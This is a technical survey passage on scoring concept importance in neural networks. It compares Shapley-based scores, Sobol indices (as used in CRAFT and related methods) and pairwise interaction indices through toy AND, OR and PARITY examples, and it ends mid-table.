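- **Additivity:** if one adds two completeness functions together, each concept's scores add up too.

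The sums of products above show why only one solution satisfies all four axioms. Each term can be treated as a separate game. The dummy axiom assigns zero to concepts outside the term, while symmetry and efficiency divide its coefficient equally among the concepts inside. By additivity, each concept's score is the sum of its shares from all the terms.

A class-specific version of the score computes the numerator, recovered accuracy minus chance accuracy, only on examples of one class, but keeps the denominator for the whole dataset. A concept's overall score is the average of its class scores, weighted by class size.

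#### Recoverable accuracy and effects on the output

PARITY behaves like AND when measured by completeness, i.e. recoverable accuracy. Yeh and colleagues give the example of an XOR of m concepts, each present half the time independently of the others. Any m − 1 of them give no information about the answer, so their completeness is 0, while all m have a completeness of 1. For PARITY with two concepts, each concept therefore gets a ConceptSHAP score of one half, whereas the Shapley values of the output for a single image with both concepts present were 0.

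An AND of concepts can also have the same completeness values as an OR. Suppose every image shows either all three car parts or none. The network trained in step 2 can learn that a wheel always comes with a window and a bumper, so any one concept is enough to rebuild the full activation. Every non-empty set of concepts then has a completeness of 1, even though the original network needs all three parts. ConceptSHAP scores therefore depend on which concepts occur together in the data, as well as on how the upper network uses them.

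In the published NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2020), one reviewer called the XOR example more pathological than typical, because a subset of concepts usually gives partial information. That's a fair point about how often such cases occur, but recovering a label is still different from changing an output, and the difference also appears in the film-review experiment.

#### Experiments

Yeh and colleagues built a synthetic dataset of images with up to 15 kinds of shape, each present half the time. Only five shapes determined the 15 labels, through logical formulas such as "shapes 2 and 3, or shapes 4 and 5". A five-layer network trained on 48,000 images reached an accuracy of 0.999. Yeh and colleagues' method finds concepts by maximizing completeness, while keeping each concept close to its best-matching patches and different from the other concepts. For this method and others, eight people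 looked at the image patches closest to each of the method's five concepts and named the shape the patches shared. People identified all five relevant shapes from the concepts found by Yeh and colleagues' method, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for K-means and 3.0 for ACE.

The formulas specify exactly which shapes act together, so comparing the importance scores with them would have been a good test of the scores. The experiment instead tested whether people could recognize the shapes.

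For photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the method started with 70 concepts and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. Grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large dark eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. Ten people saw examples of a concept and picked another image of it from three options. They were right 73% of the time for concepts from this method, 60% for those from K-means and 27% for those from PCA.

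In the film-review experiment, ConceptSHAP scores can be compared directly with effects on the output. Yeh and colleagues appended five phrases typical of a concept to every test review and measured the average prediction, where higher means more positive. The average was 0.516 without extra phrases and 0.498 with five random sentences.

| Concept | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with its phrases added |
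|---|---|---|
| 1: direct criticism ("worst", "awful") | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2: milder negative wording ("not", "doesn't") | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3: comments about the plot | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4: strong praise ("excellent", "perfect") | 0.141 | 0.678 |

Direct criticism lowered the prediction much more than milder negative wording, but had a lower ConceptSHAP score. Strong praise also had a larger effect than comments about the plot, but a lower score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps to detect weakly negative reviews that direct criticism would miss. It would then improve accuracy even if it has less effect on the prediction for any one review. Appending phrases is different from removing concepts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that reading these scores as effects on the output would be misleading.

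The four scores sum to 0.901, but by the efficiency property of Shapley values they should sum to the completeness of 0.97. The gap may come from estimating the Shapley values by regression, or from the empty set of concepts scoring slightly above zero.

### Shapley values among neighbouring segments

Computing exact Shapley values for n players requires evaluating 2ⁿ coalitions, which is impractical if every segment of an image is a separate player. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang et al., 2021) reduces the computation by letting each segment interact only with its neighbours. Its method, CONE-SHAP, divides each image into segments at three levels of detail and clusters the segments into 20 concepts per class. A segment's neighbours are those that touch it and those that belong to the same concept. The method samples five neighbours and computes how much the segment contributes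 to the class logit when different subsets of these neighbours are removed from the image. A concept's score is the average contribution of all its segments.

CONE-SHAP keeps everything outside the sampled neighbourhood in the image. If a wheel, a window and a bumper are not neighbours, each therefore gets the plain removal score, which is 1 under AND and 0 under OR. If all three are neighbours and the sample includes them, each gets the Shapley value of one third. Two networks that combine parts in the same way can therefore get different scores because the parts are further apart in one set of photographs. Li and colleagues assume that segments outside the neighbourhood hardly affect a segment's contribution, but parts on opposite sides of an object could easily violate this assumption.

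The method was tested on Inception-V3 with 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table shows the network's percentage accuracy after the highest-scoring concepts are removed from the images or added to blank ones.

| Method | Top concept removed | Top five removed | Top concept added | Top five added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, with TCAV scores | 61.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 48.6 |
| Occlusion | 34.6 | 8.4 | 44.4 | 61.4 |
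| Sampled Shapley values | 34.5 | 5.9 | 44.6 | 63.4 |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.2 | 4.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 |

CONE-SHAP did best in every column, but plain removal, which doesn't average over combinations, achieved most of the same advantage over ACE. Leaving out either kind of neighbour made little difference. With the top five concepts removed, accuracy was 4.9% in both cases. The results support CONE-SHAP as a way to rank concepts, but they give little evidence about whether it has captured interactions. Li and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a guitar, whose strings help the network only if the body is also visible. CONE-SHAP would score the strings and the body separately, but it would not score their combination.

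### Taking the minimum instead of the average

MinShap, the redundancy test by Zheng and Raskutti, uses the minimum contribution because redundant features can have high Shapley values. In their example, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and only X₃ directly influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, even though X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so MinShap correctly selects only X₃.

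Zheng and Raskutti assume that a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set, an assumption called null monotonicity. Under this assumption, a feature's minimum contribution is 0 exactly when its removal score is 0. AND violates the assumption because each part has a minimum contribution of 0 but a removal score of 1.

Under OR, the minimum and the removal score are both 0, and each part is redundant as long as another remains. But discarding all three because of these scores would take the output from 1 to 0. It is safer to discard one concept and then recompute the scores for the rest.

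Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity for statistical prediction from assumptions about how the variables cause one another. One assumption, faithfulness, rules out cases such as XOR, where each cause on its own looks unrelated to the outcome. They argue that the assumption is plausible for SAE features because SAEs represent activations as roughly additive combinations. But the toy ReLU networks show that an additive activation does not imply an additive output. Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that interactions between features can break the assumption, and they leave tests on large neural networks to future work.

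The minimum is also less necessary for a fixed network, because one can check whether a concept is redundant given all the others by computing its removal score directly. It is more useful in statistics, where researchers must estimate each contribution from limited data. Zheng and Raskutti found that combining many orders gave more stable selections in that setting.

### What a Shapley value means

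The usual defence of Shapley values is that they divide a total according to stated axioms and are not meant to describe structure. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) introduces them as a method of dividing the payout of a cooperative game. On this view, giving every part one third in AND, OR and SUM is not an error, because the total is 1 and the parts are interchangeable, so efficiency and symmetry require equal shares.

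Several critics argue that Shapley values are the wrong thing to compute for an explanation. They start from minimal sufficient sets, which are sets of features that guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0, and others in which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to averaging over all coalitions, arguing that all of them may be acceptable in game theory but an explanation should leave some out.

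PARITY is a simple case where a relevant concept can have a Shapley value of 0. When A and B are both present, knowing only one of them does not determine the output, so both are relevant. Their Shapley values are both 0 if "absent" means a coefficient of zero, but both −1/4 if it means the concept is equally likely to be present or not. The failure therefore depends partly on the removal rule, not only on the Shapley formula.

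Minimal sufficient sets also give information that a single score per concept cannot. For an output of 1, AND has one such set, containing all three parts, while OR has three sets with one part each. The sets do not distinguish AND from SUM, because SUM also needs all three parts to reach 1. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) points out that Shapley values cannot be computed from the minimal sets alone, because the formula also uses other coalitions, which suggests that minimal sets and Shapley values largely measure different things.

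Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that even if one accepts Shapley values as a way to divide the total, the division depends on which features are included. Suppose the output is 1 only if a wheel and a window are both present. Each concept gets one half. If the extraction algorithm instead finds two copies of the window concept, either of which is enough, then by Kumar and colleagues' formulas the wheel's share rises to two thirds and each copy of the window gets one sixth. The wheel now looks four times as important as either window concept, although the network hasn't changed. This matters in practice for concept-based explanations because the user often chooses the number of concepts.

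Sarpong and Commey come closer to defending Shapley values. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers, so they conclude that researchers should report the assumptions behind their scores. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that Shapley values are simply wrong, but someone who defends a score as a fair share of the total cannot also use it to predict what will happen when the concept is removed.

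Publishing each concept's removal score along with the effect of adding it when no other concepts are present would help with such predictions. Computing both for n concepts takes at most 2n + 2 evaluations of the upper network per image, and together they distinguish AND, OR and SUM, which have identical Shapley values.

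## First-order and total-order Sobol indices

Removing a concept tests it with all the others present, and adding it alone tests it with none of them, but most coalitions lie in between. Sobol indices cover these too, because they measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept when concepts are kept or removed at random. The first-order index counts only what a concept does on its own, while the total-order index also counts what it does jointly with others. Comparing the two shows whether a concept takes part in any interaction, but CRAFT and several later methods report only the total-order index.

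Ilya Sobol' introduced the indices in the early 1990s for sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. Here the uncertain inputs are the random decisions to keep or remove each concept.

### Splitting the output into uncorrelated pieces

Suppose a fair coin decides, separately for each of d concepts, whether to keep it. Let the mask mᵢ be 1 if concept i stays and 0 if it goes, and let Y be the resulting output v(S). The Hoeffding decomposition writes Y as a constant plus one piece for every concept, every pair and every larger set:

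Y = f₀ + sum of fᵢ + sum of fᵢⱼ + … + f₁₂…d.

The constant f₀ is the average output over all masks. The other pieces come from averaging and subtracting:

- fᵢ = E[Y | mᵢ] − f₀
- fᵢⱼ = E[Y | mᵢ, mⱼ] − fᵢ − fⱼ − f₀

E[Y | mᵢ] is the average output for a given value of mᵢ. The piece for a larger set is the output averaged over all masks outside the set, minus the pieces for every smaller set inside it. Owen (2016) introduces the idea in *Sobol’ Indices* with made-up potato yields for three fertilizers and four varieties. The interaction is what remains of a yield after subtracting the average yield, the fertilizer's effect and the variety's effect.

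For AND, the average output is 1/8, because one coalition in eight gives 1. The average is 1/4 with the wheel kept and 0 without it, so the wheel's own piece is +1/8 when it is kept and −1/8 when it is removed. With both the wheel and window kept, the average is 1/2. Subtracting the overall average and the two single pieces leaves 1/8 for the pair. Across all cases, each of the seven pieces (three single concepts, three pairs and one triple) is either +1/8 or −1/8.

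The formula AND = abc has only one term because it measures effects from the empty set. The Hoeffding decomposition measures them from the average. The wheel raises the output of AND on average, so it has its own term in the decomposition.

The decomposition is useful because the variances of the pieces add up to the variance of Y. Each piece averages to zero over any one of its own masks. Any two different pieces have at least one mask that appears in only one of them, and averaging their product over that mask gives zero. The pieces are therefore uncorrelated. This argument requires independent masks, but it doesn't require the concepts to be independent in the data, since the experimenter draws the masks. (Perturbations that follow the correlations between concepts do cause problems, because the decomposition is then no longer unique, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects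 estimation* (2026) notes.)

### The two indices

The first-order index of concept i is the share of variance that belongs to its own piece:

Fᵢ = Var(E[Y | mᵢ]) / Var(Y).

The total-order index adds up the shares of all the pieces that contain i. An equivalent definition fixes all the other masks, measures the variance that mᵢ still causes, and averages that over the other masks:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

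In AND, each of the seven pieces has variance 1/64, which is 1/7 of the total. One piece depends on the wheel alone, and four pieces, including that one, involve the wheel, so F = 1/7 and T = 4/7.

| Response function | First-order index, each concept | Total-order index, each concept | Sum of first-order indices | Sum of total-order indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 12/7 |
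| OR | 1/7 | 4/7 | 3/7 | 12/7 |
| SUM | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| PARITY | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In PARITY, the average output is 1/2 whether A is kept or removed, so A has no first-order effect. But once we know whether B is present, A determines the output, so its total-order index is 1.

The gap T − F is zero for every concept in SUM and positive for every concept in the other three. The gsa-module software guide *Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices* describes this difference as the amount of all interactions involving an input. A positive gap is a reliable sign that a concept interacts with something, but it leaves out two important details.

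Sobol indices don't show the direction of an interaction. When the wheel and the window are both kept, their interaction term is +1/8 in AND and −1/8 in OR. Squaring removes the sign, so complementary and redundant concepts get identical indices. Squaring also removes the sign of a concept's own effect. If Y = a − b, both concepts get an index of 1/2, although one raises the output and the other lowers it.

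The indices also don't identify which concepts interact. Suppose we add a fourth concept, headlight. One network outputs how many of the pairs wheel–window and bumper–headlight are complete, and another does the same for wheel–bumper and window–headlight. Every concept in both networks has F = 1/6 and T = 1/3, so the indices don't distinguish the two pairings. Identifying the pairs requires an index for each pair, and signed interaction indices also give the direction of the interaction.

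Total-order indices can sum to more than 1 because they count a pair's piece twice, a triple's three times, and so on. Owen calls the sum the mean dimension of the function. It equals 1 only if the function is additive, and its excess over 1 is an upper limit on the share of variance due to interactions. If a full set of total-order indices sums to 1.05, interactions account for at most 5% of the variance. For AND, the limit is 5/7 and the actual share is 4/7. Readers can use this limit to check published scores, but only if the scores cover every concept and haven't been rescaled to sum to 1.

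### Shapley shares of variance

The total-order index counts shared variance several times, while the first-order index leaves it out. A Shapley value offers a compromise. Instead of dividing the output for one image among the concepts, as in the previous section, we can divide the variance. The "value" of a set of concepts is then the share of variance that its masks explain together. With independent masks, the result is

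sum over all sets containing i of (the set's share of variance / the size of the set).

A concept's Shapley share includes all of its own piece, half the piece of each pair it belongs to, a third of each triple's, and so on. The first-order index counts only the concept's own piece and the total-order index counts all of these pieces in full, so the Shapley share must lie between them. Owen (2014) proved this and pointed out that the two Sobol indices, which are easier to compute, therefore bound the share. Plischke (2022) gives a tighter upper bound, the midpoint of the two indices, which holds because the share includes at most half of any joint piece. The share equals the midpoint when all interactions are between pairs.

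For AND, the share is 1/7 + 2 × 1/14 + 1/21 = 1/3, just below the midpoint of 5/14. It is also 1/3 for OR and SUM, so these shares don't distinguish the three functions, and neither did the Shapley values of the output. The shares do better for PARITY, where A and B each get 1/2. Their Shapley values were 0 because the positive and negative contributions cancelled, which can't happen with variances.

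Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, named these shares Shapley effects and studied them for dependent inputs. They showed empirically that when inputs are dependent, the first-order and total-order indices, even used together, can be a poor measure of how sensitive the output is to each input. When masks are independent, the main advantage of Shapley effects is that they sum to 1, which suits a bar chart. They still don't show which concepts interact, so Rabitti and Borgonovo proposed a separate index for interactions in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*.

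### How CRAFT scores concepts

CRAFT's importance score is the total-order index. After extracting 25 concepts for a class, Fel and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Take the concept coefficients u₁, …, u₂₅.
2. Draw 25 independent masks, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and multiply each coefficient by its mask.
3. Rebuild the activation from the weakened concepts and run the upper network on it.
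4. Repeat with many sets of masks and estimate each concept's total-order index from the outputs.

TCAV relies on gradients, which are noisy in large networks and get noisier the further the chosen layer is from the output. Sobol indices avoid this problem because they are estimated by masking concepts, which measures larger changes and needs no gradients.

Step 4 uses the Jansen estimator, which for concept i compares the output for one set of masks with the output after redrawing only mᵢ. On average, half the squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance, so half the average squared difference over many comparisons estimates the numerator of Tᵢ. Dividing this estimate by the variance of the outputs gives Tᵢ.

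CRAFT takes its masks from a Sobol sequence, whose points cover the space of possible masks more evenly than random draws, so it needs fewer masks for the same accuracy. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that such sequences helped a related method, which scores image regions instead of concepts, run in half the computing time of earlier methods.

#### Deletion, insertion and human tests

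Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with the TCAV ranking in deletion and insertion tests on more than 100,000 images. The Sobol ranking made the class logit fall faster on deletion and rise faster on insertion. The result also held for concepts from PCA and two other factorization methods.

This is good evidence that CRAFT ranks concepts better than TCAV, but TCAV is easy to beat on these tests because it ignores how much of a concept is present. It is much weaker evidence that counting interactions helps. A test of that would compare rankings by first-order and total-order indices at a layer where concepts can interact, since the two rankings are the same at the penultimate layer.

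CRAFT also helped people predict how a classifier that separates huskies from wolves would label new images. By the last session of the experiment, participants were right 95.5% of the time with CRAFT explanations, 72.7% with ACE and 62.9% without any explanation. CRAFT helped less on a leaf task and not at all on one with two kinds of fox. The CRAFT explanations also included heatmaps showing where each concept appeared, so these results reflect the whole explanation and are only weak evidence about the importance scores.

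#### What the total leaves open

CRAFT gives one number per concept, and a high number can come from the concept's own effect or from a joint effect with other concepts. Suppose Y = a + PARITY(b, c). The variance splits evenly between a and the joint effect of b and c, so all three concepts have a total-order index of 1/2, even though a acts alone and b and c act only through each other. The first-order indices of a, b and c are 1/2, 0 and 0, which would show this difference.

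In Fel and colleagues' opening example, a ResNet50 labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and CRAFT finds that the two most influential concepts are "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when shovelling snow. Someone trying to fix the error would want to know whether dirt alone is enough to produce the label or whether it takes both concepts. Both could have high total-order indices in either case.

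### Squared contributions under a linear upper network

If the upper network is linear, the output is b plus the sum of cᵢmᵢ, where cᵢ is the fixed contribution of concept i. There are no joint pieces. The variance of each single piece is cᵢ² times the variance of its mask, and all masks have the same variance, so

Fᵢ = Tᵢ = cᵢ² / (sum of all cⱼ²).

This holds for both uniform and binary masks. A total-order index at the penultimate layer is therefore an indirect way to compute squared contributions. The contributions themselves are easier to obtain, and they are more informative because squaring changes them in two ways.

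Squaring the contributions exaggerates the differences between them. Contributions of 3, 2 and 1 make up 50%, 33% and 17% of their total, but their Sobol indices are 64%, 29% and 7%.

The Sobol index also ignores the sign of a contribution, which can distort the ranking. NMF coefficients are never negative, but a concept can still lower the logit if its direction has a negative weight in the logit. With contributions of 3, −2 and 1, the Sobol index ranks the −2 concept second. Deleting the top two concepts then lowers the logit by only 1, because deleting the second raises it by 2. Deleting the concepts with contributions of 3 and 1 would lower it by 4. The Sobol ranking can therefore score poorly on a deletion test even at the layer where an optimal ranking is easy to find.

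### COCKATIEL and FACE

Two later methods adopted CRAFT's score. One is *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023), which applies it to text classifiers, including versions of the language model RoBERTa that judge whether a review is positive. COCKATIEL uses NMF to extract concepts from the last layer's activations for whole texts or sentences. It ranks the concepts by total-order index, using the same Jansen estimator and quasi-random sampling as CRAFT, although its written definition has a general random mask instead of uniform masks. To show what a concept means, it removes words or clauses from the text and measures how much the concept's coefficient drops.

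In *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) uses the ranking in a method called TaCo, which removes from a text's representation the concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender. If two concepts are redundant, so that either is enough to reveal the attribute, both have high total-order indices, but the attribute is still predictable after one is removed. It therefore makes sense to check predictability after each removal.

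*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Sobol score but changes the extraction step. Ordinary NMF minimises only the error in the rebuilt activations, and even small errors can change the prediction. For the class "train", a ResNet-34 classified every test image correctly from the original activations, but only 40% of them from CRAFT's rebuilt activations. FACE adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the original and rebuilt activations, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The Sobol indices measure how the output varies for rebuilt activations, so if the reconstruction changes the prediction, they describe the wrong behaviour.

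The next table gives Bhusal and colleagues' results for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. A higher insertion score means that accuracy recovers faster, and a higher deletion score means that it drops faster. The Gini index is close to 1 when a few concepts have nearly all the importance.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
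| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |

Bhusal and colleagues take a high Gini index as a sign that an explanation is simple. They work at the penultimate layer, usually with a linear step above it, so the Sobol indices of the logit are squared contributions. Squaring alone makes scores look more concentrated. It raises the Gini index of contributions of 3, 2 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.38. The comparison between the three methods may still be fair if they all use the same score, but the high Gini values partly reflect the choice of score.

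They also argue that the penalty makes the softmax function behave almost linearly around the rebuilt activation. That seems too strong, because the penalty compares predictions only when all concepts are at full strength. It doesn't directly limit how predictions change when masks weaken the concepts, and the Sobol indices are computed from those changes.

### How the masks change the answer

All the indices in the first table are calculated assuming that each concept is present half the time. CRAFT uses uniform masks instead, which can give different indices for the same network.

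To extend AND to partial strengths, we can multiply the three masks: Y = m₁m₂m₃. A uniform mask has a mean of 1/2, a mean square of 1/3 and a variance of 1/12. The variance of Y is then

(1/3)³ − (1/2)⁶ = 37/1728.

For a given m₁, the average output is m₁/4. As m₁ varies, this average has a variance of 1/16 × 1/12 = 9/1728, so F = 9/37. For given m₂ and m₃, the variance due to m₁ is (m₂m₃)²/12, which averages 1/9 × 1/12 = 16/1728, so T = 16/37. The share of variance due to interactions, which is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices, falls from 4/7 to 10/37.

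The result also depends on how the network responds to weakened concepts. The toy ReLU network for AND, max(0, s − 2), matches the product on all eight coalitions, but it outputs 0 unless the mask sum s exceeds 2. Under uniform masks, its interaction share is 0.55, about twice that of the product.

| Function and masks | First-order index | Total-order index | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
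| AND, each concept kept with probability 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| AND as a product, uniform masks | 0.243 | 0.432 | 0.270 |
| AND as a ReLU network, uniform masks | 0.150 | 0.558 | 0.551 |
| AND, each concept kept with probability 0.9 | 0.299 | 0.369 | 0.103 |
| OR, each concept kept with probability 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.901 | 0.973 |

In the last two rows, most concepts stay in place. The window and bumper are usually present, so under AND, removing the wheel nearly always has the same effect, and AND looks almost additive. Under OR, removing the wheel matters only in the rare cases when the other two are also gone, so nearly all the variance comes from interactions. Keeping each concept with probability 0.1 reverses the two results. Running the test at both settings can therefore distinguish AND from OR, which keeping each concept with probability 0.5 cannot do. SUM gives 1/3 for both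 indices at every setting.

The best choice of distribution depends on the question. With 25 concepts and even odds, the chance of keeping all of them is about 1 in 33 million, as is the chance that 25 uniform masks all exceed one half. Both experiments therefore describe activations far from those of a real image, with about half of each concept's strength missing on average. To study how the network treats nearly complete images, it is better to keep each concept with high probability. To study a few specific parts, one can vary only those and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

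Dividing by Var(Y) can also mislead. Indices of 4/7 look the same whether the logit varies by 10 or by 0.01. If the output never changes, as under AND when the image shows no window, the variance is 0 and the indices are undefined. Reporting Var(Y) avoids both problems.

### Estimating the gap

With up to about ten concepts and masks of 0 and 1, one can compute both indices exactly by running every coalition (1,024 for ten concepts). With 25 concepts or with uniform masks, sampling is necessary.

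Estimating F and T separately and then subtracting adds avoidable noise. For SUM, the true gap is 0. With 1,000 samples, the Jansen estimator for T and an unbiased estimator from Owen's slides for F, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.05, so a purely additive network could easily appear to have an interaction.

A better procedure follows from the same identities. It makes the same change to one concept against two independent backgrounds:

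1. Draw two independent sets of masks, x and z.
2. For concept i, compute D, the output for x minus the output for x with its i-th mask taken from z.
3. Compute D′, the output for z with its i-th mask taken from x, minus the output for z.
4. Repeat for N pairs of x and z, and for every concept.

D and D′ both measure the effect of switching concept i from its value in z to its value in x, with different values for the other concepts. Three averages over the N pairs then give everything needed:

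- First-order index: average of D × D′ / 2, divided by Var(Y)
- Total-order index: average of (D² + D′²) / 4, divided by Var(Y)
- Gap: average of (D − D′)² / 4, divided by Var(Y)

If a concept always has the same effect, D equals D′ every time and the estimated gap is zero, apart from rounding. For the wheel in AND, the true gap is 3/7, or about 0.43. With N = 1,000 and random masks, the standard error is about 0.03, ignoring the error in Var(Y), so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.37 to 0.48.

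The procedure takes 2d + 2 runs of the upper network for each pair, or 52 for 25 concepts. The sensitivity-analysis library GEMSEO needs only d + 2 when it estimates first-order and total-order indices without second-order ones. With N = 1,000 pairs, the two methods take 52,000 and 27,000 runs per image. Both take little compute when the upper network is a single linear step, but the gap between total-order and first-order indices is then zero. Earlier layers may require using fewer images or testing only the most important concepts.

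Shapley effects need not take much more computation than Sobol indices. *Computing Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis* (2021) reduced the exact calculation for k inputs from k! × k evaluations to 2ᵏ, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) gives a sampling method for independent inputs that needs only k + 1 evaluations per sample.

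#### Confidence intervals

For ordinary random masks, a bootstrap gives confidence intervals. It resamples the N pairs with replacement, recomputes the gap and Var(Y) each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. It must keep all the outputs from one pair together, because the estimates for different concepts share some of those outputs.

Points from a Sobol sequence are not independent, so this bootstrap does not apply to them. Instead, one can repeat the whole calculation with several independently randomized sequences and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results. In an example from Owen, with 50 repetitions of 10,000 points each, the estimated mean dimension of a function with 500 inputs was 1.0052, with an interval from 1.0036 to 1.0068, so the function is almost but not exactly additive.

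An interval for a single image covers only the error from sampling masks. A claim about a whole class, such as "the network needs wheels and windows together to recognize cars", also has to allow for differences between images. To support such a claim, one should compute the gap for each image and resample the images, because even thousands of extra masks for one photograph provide no information about other images.

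## Measuring which concepts act together

A gap between a concept's total-order and first-order Sobol indices shows that the concept interacts with something, but not with what or in which direction. To find out, we have to test concepts in pairs or larger sets. For two concepts i and j, the basic measurement combines four outputs:

Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

Here S is the context, the set of other concepts kept in the activation. The difference is what i adds when j is present minus what i adds when j is absent. In that context, the two concepts are complementary if the difference is positive and redundant if it is negative, and their effects add up if it is zero.

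The next table gives the difference for wheel and window. The MAJORITY function gives 1 when at least two of the three parts are present.

| Context | AND | OR | SUM | MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bumper absent | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| bumper present | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The number of contexts for a pair grows from these two with three concepts to 2²³, or about 8.4 million, with 25. An interaction index reduces them to one number, usually a weighted average. The main indices all start from the same difference but use different weights.

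### Five indices and what each preserves

Harsanyi dividends, also called Möbius coefficients, use only the empty context. A pair's dividend is Δᵢⱼ(∅), and larger sets have a similar alternating sum:

h(T) = sum over all S inside T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S).

Dividends are the coefficients in the sums of products introduced with the Shapley value. OR = a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc therefore has a dividend of 1 for each part, −1 for each pair and 1 for the triple. AND = abc has only one nonzero dividend, which is 1 for the triple. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes functions like AND as one pure interaction between all their members. Dividends lose no information about v, because the dividends of all the subsets of S add up to exactly v(S). But there can be 2ⁿ − 1 of them besides the constant, which soon becomes too many to read as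 n grows.

The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same total weight:

Iᵢⱼ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × Δᵢⱼ(S).

The Shapley interaction index satisfies the recursive axiom, which links it to the Shapley value. The index for concepts i and j equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. Suppose the output is the AND of wheel, window and bumper. If the window is always present, the wheel and the bumper share the output equally, so the wheel has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the window is always absent, the wheel has a Shapley value of 0. The index for the wheel and the window is therefore 1/2. If the output is the OR of the three concepts, the two values are 0 and 1/2, so the index is −1/2.

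The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻², as if a fair coin decided whether to keep each of the other concepts. With fair-coin masks, a pair's term in the Hoeffding decomposition is a quarter of its Banzhaf index when both concepts are present. That term is 1/8 for AND and −1/8 for OR. Sobol indices square these terms and so lose the sign, which the Banzhaf index keeps.

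When two concepts are merged, the Banzhaf interaction index between the merged concept and another concept is the sum of the two original indices. This is useful because extraction algorithms may split or merge concepts when the user changes the number of concepts. Suppose the output is 1 if there is a wheel and at least one of three copies of a window concept. The wheel's Banzhaf index with each copy is 1/4, and if we merge two of the copies, its index with the merged concept is 1/2. The Shapley interaction index doesn't add up in this way, since two scores of 1/3 become one score of 1/2. However, merging can still change the Banzhaf index for concepts that weren't merged. In this example, the wheel's index with the third copy also rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

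The remaining two indices require the user to set a maximum order, which is the size of the largest sets that get a score. At order 2, single concepts and pairs get scores and triples do not. Both indices keep the efficiency property of Shapley values, meaning that all the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). The Shapley interaction index lacks this property. For an AND of n concepts, its pair scores alone sum to n/2, although the output is only 1, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*.

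One can restore the total by subtracting half of each pair's index from the Shapley values of its two members, but this can make a helpful concept look harmful. Suppose each of three parts adds 1 to the output and all three together add a bonus of c. The single scores become 1 − c/6, which is negative once c exceeds 6. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3, which does not follow from their formula.)

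Their own Shapley-Taylor index adds the rule that an AND between several concepts must not affect the scores of any smaller set below the maximum order. At order 2, a single concept's score is what it adds to the empty set, v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, we put all the concepts in random order, take S to be those that come before both members of the pair, and average Δᵢⱼ(S) over the orders. For wheel and window, S contains the bumper only if the bumper comes first, which happens in a third of the orders. The pair's score is therefore 1/3 under AND and −2/3 under OR. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that the rule favours interactions of the maximum order, whose scores also include the effects of all larger interactions.

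Shapley values are the coefficients of the best additive approximation to v under a particular weighting of the coalitions. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) keeps that weighting, adds interaction terms up to the maximum order, and uses the best-fitting coefficients as scores. The fit has to be exact for the empty and full coalitions, which gives efficiency. For an AND of three parts with a maximum order of 2, each part scores −1/6 and each pair 1/2. The fitted formula therefore predicts −1/6 for one part, 1/6 for two and 1 for all three, where the true outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The negative scores improve the fit, even though adding a wheel never lowers the true output.

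| Index | AND | OR | SUM | MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction (pair) | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
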